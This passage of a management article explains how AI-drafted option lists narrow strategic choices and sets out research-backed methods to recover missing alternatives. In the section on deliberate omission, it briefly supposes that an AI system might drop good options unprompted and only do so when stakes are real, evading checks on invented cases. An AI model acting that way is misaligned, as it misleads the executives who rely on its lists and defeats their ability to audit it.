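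There are signs that AI narrows a group's range of ideas in practice. Barton and colleagues cite research by their firm in which AI's fairly uniform output reduced a group's diversity of thought by 41 percent. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, in which scientists who used AI tools were more productive, but scientists as a whole studied a narrower range of topics. Scientists choosing topics are at least making real and consequential decisions, unlike people who invent fitness products for a study.

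AI can also hurt a company by suggesting the same options to its competitors. If three manufacturers ask similar models what to do with an underused plant and all three retool for the same growing market, each will face two rivals it didn't expect, even if the option looked excellent on every list. In Capgemini's survey, 42 percent of executives put stagnating ideas from industry-wide AI use among their top three risks. The risk is smaller for a company that only wants to reduce its payroll costs, because a good payroll system works just as well when competitors buy it too.

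### Inherited bias and deliberate omission

An AI-drafted list may lack a good option because the model seldom produces options of that kind, just as an operations director who has spent a career running plants may never think of selling one. The model may be able to produce the option if someone asks differently. Deng and colleagues got much more varied ideas from the same model by changing only the instructions, so a narrow first list is not a sign that the model is withholding options.

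People can also use AI to leave options out on purpose. An operations director who wants to keep a large plant can ask for ten ways to keep it running and give the committee the results. The list will look thorough, but it won't include closing or selling the plant. AI also makes it easier to defeat a rule that requires a minimum number of options, because it can generate as many weak ones as the drafter needs.

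The company that supplies the AI system could do something similar, for instance by having it favor options that require the supplier's other products.

An AI system might also leave out good options without anyone instructing it to. The experiments on strategy and idea diversity weren't designed to detect deliberate omission of any kind.

An inherited preference should appear in much the same form whoever asks, so researchers can measure it by asking a model the same question thousands of times, as Romasanta and colleagues did. Deliberate omission is harder to find this way if it depends on what is at stake. A model could give a full list of options for an invented plant but leave some out for a real one, where nobody has a complete list to check it against.

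## How can executives obtain alternatives the drafter left out?

Executives can find some missing alternatives by writing down their objectives and their own options before they read the drafter's list. Once they have the list, they can ask what they would do if every option on it were forbidden, ask the drafter which options it dropped, and check how many of the listed options differ in substance.

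These steps probably work best as a fixed routine, because an executive who has to remember to be skeptical in the meeting will often forget. *Behavioral Strategy and the Strategic Decision Architecture of the Firm* argues that companies gain more from redesigning how they make decisions than from warning executives about their biases, which are hard to correct even when people know about them.

### State the objectives first

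Before anyone asks for proposals, each executive can write down what the decision should achieve. The group then combines the lists and looks for options that would serve each objective, then each pair of objectives. Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, also advises against describing a decision as "whether to do something", because this leaves the alternative unspecified. For example, executives could ask how to stop losing money on a site, which invites several proposals, instead of whether to close the plant, which invites one.

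He gives the example of a company whose expensive consumer product stopped selling in a recession. A survey showed that former customers disliked the price, so the division manager looked only for ways to cut costs. Quality fell, the remaining customers left, and the product failed. If she had asked how to make the product more profitable, she could also have considered advertising, better quality or even a higher price.

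People leave out many of their own objectives when they list them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked students to write down everything that mattered to them in a decision, such as which business school to attend. They then showed the students a longer list and asked them to tick every objective that applied. In three experiments, the students had thought of only about half of the objectives they ticked. Among 70 executive-MBA students, 35 percent had missed the objective they later ranked first. Even with a week to think, 28 students who were choosing summer internships missed 7.9 of their 14.8 objectives on average.

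Ticking an objective is easier than thinking of it, so some of the ticks may have meant little. But the internship students rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance, not far below the 7.4 they gave their own. They gave only 2.9 to a decoy objective the researchers had added.

Executives did no better. In the 1990s, the disk-drive maker Seagate bought about a dozen software firms and had to combine them into one company. Keeney interviewed 12 of its executives for about an hour each and sent them written summaries to correct. Together they named 39 objectives, and they agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, but each had named an average of only 14. Just seven of the 12 mentioned significant profits, though the other five presumably wanted them too.

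Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence that these omissions led to worse decisions. Nutt found that decisions lasted longer when managers began with an objective, but those managers may have differed in other ways. The evidence that objectives help people think of alternatives is better. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) ran five studies of important personal decisions. In the first, people thought of fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. In the other four, using objectives as prompts increased the number and quality of the alternatives. According to *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, the prompts helped experienced and inexperienced people alike.

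Some of these alternatives were easier to list in large numbers than an executive's would be, because they could be combined. In one experiment Keeney describes, more than 200 students at German universities listed ways to get more out of an internship. On average, they thought of 6.66 and ticked another 11.27 on the researchers' list. A student can both ask for a specific project and get to know supervisors, two of the options on that list, while a company deciding whether to close a plant or retool it has to choose one.

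After the attack on the World Trade Center, Keeney also tried the method on experts at a workshop on evacuating large buildings. More than 30 specialists first suggested 221 alternatives. They then wrote down their objectives, and the next day they used the combined objectives to suggest another 179. The workshop had no comparison group, so some of the 179 may have come just from trying a second time.

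People can add a lot to a list on a second try if they believe they have missed something. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship and then add to the list. Students who were only told to review their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Those who first read that people usually miss more than half added 2.77, and those who were also told to aim for at least nine more added 4.87. The additions were about as important as the original objectives. An executive chairing a meeting can do the same by saying that the list is probably half finished and asking everyone to double it.

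The method fails when someone writes the objectives to fit a favorite proposal. If the operations director lists "keep production at the current site" as an objective, this rules out selling the plant before anyone has suggested it. Asking why the objective matters may help. If the reason is that one large customer needs fast deliveries, another plant might be able to supply that customer quickly enough.

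### Write a list before opening the AI's

Next, each executive spends about ten minutes alone writing down options and hands them in before anyone opens the AI's list. Even one good independent option can improve the decision more than a long list from a single drafter.

The order matters because people who see AI suggestions first tend to stay close to them. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 online participants to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. Participants who started with GPT-4 had ideas that overlapped more with its suggestions. They also had fewer ideas, averaging 3.9 versus 5.6, although a gap that large would appear about 6 percent of the time by chance.

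Some of the extra overlap is unsurprising, since people can't copy a suggestion they haven't seen yet. Qin and colleagues also found no significant difference in how varied each person's ideas were. More worryingly, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports that people who received strategies for thinking from a language model had less varied ideas, even after they stopped using it.

Suggestions from people can have a similar effect. In another of their 2010 experiments, Bond and colleagues gave some MBA students four sample objectives for choosing a business school, three of them about reputation or ranking. These students missed 10.8 objectives, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples. An AI system could be very useful for suggesting objectives people have missed, but only after they have written their own.

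One small study, with 29 participants, suggests that AI can broaden people's thinking. Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, asked people whether a company should tell customers about a defective product. Those who had to use AI considered an average of 2.30 kinds of perspective (such as legal or technical), compared with 0.87 for those who couldn't use it. However, Choi didn't assign participants to groups at random, and nobody had to write their own answer before consulting AI.

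A much larger experiment gives a strong reason not to keep AI out for too long. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 148 teams of three Chinese university students to different schedules for using the same AI model. The teams had 15 minutes to think of product ideas, 15 to choose and develop the best ones, and 10 for a final review.

| When the team could use AI | Experts' average creativity rating |
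|---|---|
| While thinking of ideas | 4.88 |
| While choosing and developing them | 4.52 |
| Never | 4.39 |

Teams that had AI from the start entered the second stage with an average of 19.8 ideas, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI, and then cut them to fewer than three. Teams that got AI only in the second stage submitted 73 percent more proposals than teams without AI, but the proposals weren't detectably better. Huang and colleagues think these teams kept the new ideas without much scrutiny because they had too little time left to compare them with the old ones. A committee that opens an AI's list after agreeing on a shortlist could easily do the same.

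The teams that started with AI also wrote down fewer ideas of their own, 1.3 instead of 3.9. That didn't hurt their ratings, but it could hurt a company whose managers know things that the AI doesn't.

The two experiments don't conflict, because both groups in the first one used AI before they had to choose among their ideas. The sensible order is for people to write their own lists, read the AI's, and then start removing options. None of Huang's teams had to follow that order, so it's still a guess that it works better than using AI from the start.

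Working alone can also lower the average quality of ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes research on design contests in which designers who could see the leading entries did better work on average, but less original work, than designers who couldn't. Executives should therefore share their lists once everyone has finished. The method fails if managers privately ask a chatbot for options and submit the results as their own.

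### What if every option were forbidden?

In *Decisive*, Heath and Heath suggest a "vanishing options" test, in which executives imagine that they can't choose any of the options in front of them and ask what else they could do. *Stop Jumping to Solutions!*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes settling quickly on a couple of options as a common habit among senior executives. The test could help them break it.

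The evidence for the vanishing options test is indirect. In the experiment with 295 students, 80 percent of those who only had to review their lists added nothing. People can easily answer "no" when asked "Have we missed anything?" The test doesn't allow that answer, so it may work for the same reason as the warning that lists are usually incomplete. But the students were listing objectives rather than alternatives, and they didn't have to give up any they already had.

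People usually fail the test by proposing a near copy of the forbidden option. If the committee forbids closing the plant by December, somebody will suggest closing it by March. It is better to forbid what the options have in common, which here is closing the plant at any date. If the list includes both closing the plant and selling it, the committee can forbid giving up the site.

Executives can give an AI system the same test, but they should answer it themselves first. Carichon and colleagues found that surprising or negatively framed keywords partly stopped models from returning to familiar ideas, but the models' ideas still fell within a narrow range. A model that isn't allowed to suggest retooling the plant for one growing market may just suggest retooling it for another.

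Somebody still has to develop any idea that comes out of the test. This can be worthwhile even if the committee keeps its first choice, because options sometimes actually become unavailable, as Zap's preferred partner did.

### Ask the drafter what it dropped

An executive can ask the drafter to list every option it left out, explain why it dropped each one, and say what would have to change to make that option worth considering. Checking the reasons is often easier than checking whether the list is complete. If the operations director says nobody would buy the plant, the finance director can call two possible buyers.

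Asking the drafter which options were dropped has limited value because the answer comes from the same source as the list. A director who never thought of selling the plant can't report having dropped the idea, and one who left it out on purpose can hide it again. Still, the question makes hiding it riskier. A director can easily excuse leaving an option out of a paper, but would be lying if they told the chief executive that there were no others.

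The answer is even harder to interpret when the drafter is an AI, because a model asked for five options may generate only those five. If asked which ones it dropped, it will probably still name several and give plausible reasons, whether or not they came up when it wrote the list. Those options may be well worth considering, but the executive should treat them as new suggestions rather than as a record of what the model rejected.

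A record made at the time is more useful. The executive can ask for a long list first, save it, and have a person choose the shortlist. The executive can also ask to see what the manager typed, and a company could require managers to hand in their first exchange with the AI, as Choi's participants had to. The executive would then see if the manager had asked for ten ways to keep the plant running, a request that leaves out closing it.

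Colleagues may not know which options came from AI. In Huang's experiment, only the person who asked the AI a question could see its reply. Ideas from teams that got AI late were more likely to end up in the final proposal almost word for word without appearing in the team's chat.

### Check the list itself

A list of five options may contain only one or two real alternatives. Somebody other than the drafter can check this in three steps:

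1. Merge variants, meaning options that the same objection would rule out.
2. Remove options that no one would choose, because they are impossible or because another option is at least as good on every objective and better on some. Write down the reason for each.
3. Count what remains, including the status quo only if somebody has worked out its costs and benefits.

Suppose a Canadian company that makes dental chairs asks an AI system how to enter the Japanese market. It gets five options, each with a page of benefits and risks.

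| AI-drafted option | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Open a sales subsidiary in Tokyo | Keep, as "sell directly" |
| Open a sales subsidiary in Osaka | Merge with "sell directly" |
| Open a small Tokyo office and expand it over two years | Merge with "sell directly" |
| Sign a contract with a Japanese distributor | Keep |
| Buy Japan's largest maker of dental chairs | Remove; the company can't raise the money |

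The first three options all fail if Japanese dentists won't buy from a company they have never heard of, so they count as one alternative. A distributor that the dentists already know might still succeed, so it counts as a second. Staying out of Japan doesn't count as a third, because nobody has worked out what it would bring in.

The check can also show that both options involve selling the company's existing chairs in Japan, and that both fail if the chairs are too big for Japanese clinics. To apply the vanishing options test, the executives would now suppose that the company can't sell those chairs there. Someone might then suggest designing a smaller chair with a Japanese manufacturer, or spending the money on a repair service for Canadian dentists. The AI system had little reason to suggest a repair service, because it was asked how to enter Japan. But if the company wanted to make up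 for falling sales at home, a repair service might do that just as well.

The result depends on who does the checking. An executive who dislikes distributors could call that option impossible and reduce the list to one. Someone who knows little about Japan might not see that Tokyo and Osaka need different approaches. Because the reasons are written down, others can challenge such judgments. Before removing an option, executives can also ask whether a small change would make it possible. The company can't afford to buy Japan's largest manufacturer, for example, but it may be able to buy a smaller one.

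### How much time does this take?

The basic steps are quick. Bond and colleagues' first experiment took about 15 minutes, including the time students spent on the longer list. In Qin's experiment, people who wrote their own ideas first took about 12 minutes, compared with 10 for those who started with AI. More thorough versions take much longer. The Seagate interviews took about 12 hours of executives' time before any follow-up, and the evacuation workshop ran into a third day.

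For most large decisions, half an hour before the drafter's paper arrives and another half hour afterward seems reasonable. With five executives, that adds up to five hours, which is little compared with the price of a plant or a merger. When a decision can't wait, executives can use just the vanishing options test, which takes a few minutes.

Evaluating the extra options will probably take far more time than finding them. The committee can limit itself to the one or two that differ most from the drafter's proposal and have someone other than the drafter estimate their value.

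Most of the experiments involved students or online participants, and none tested whether a company made better strategic decisions after using these methods. The support for asking the drafter what it dropped and for checking the list comes mainly from reasoning rather than experiments.

| Method | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Stating objectives | Students, including executive-MBA students | Listed objectives or alternatives for personal decisions |
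| Stating objectives | 12 Seagate executives | Listed the company's objectives |
| Stating objectives | More than 30 evacuation experts | Suggested alternatives before and after listing objectives |
| Writing a list before using AI | 60 online participants | Thought of arguments for a health claim |
| Using AI before narrowing the list | 444 university students | Designed products in teams |
| Vanishing options test (indirect evidence) | 295 MBA students | Added objectives to their own lists |
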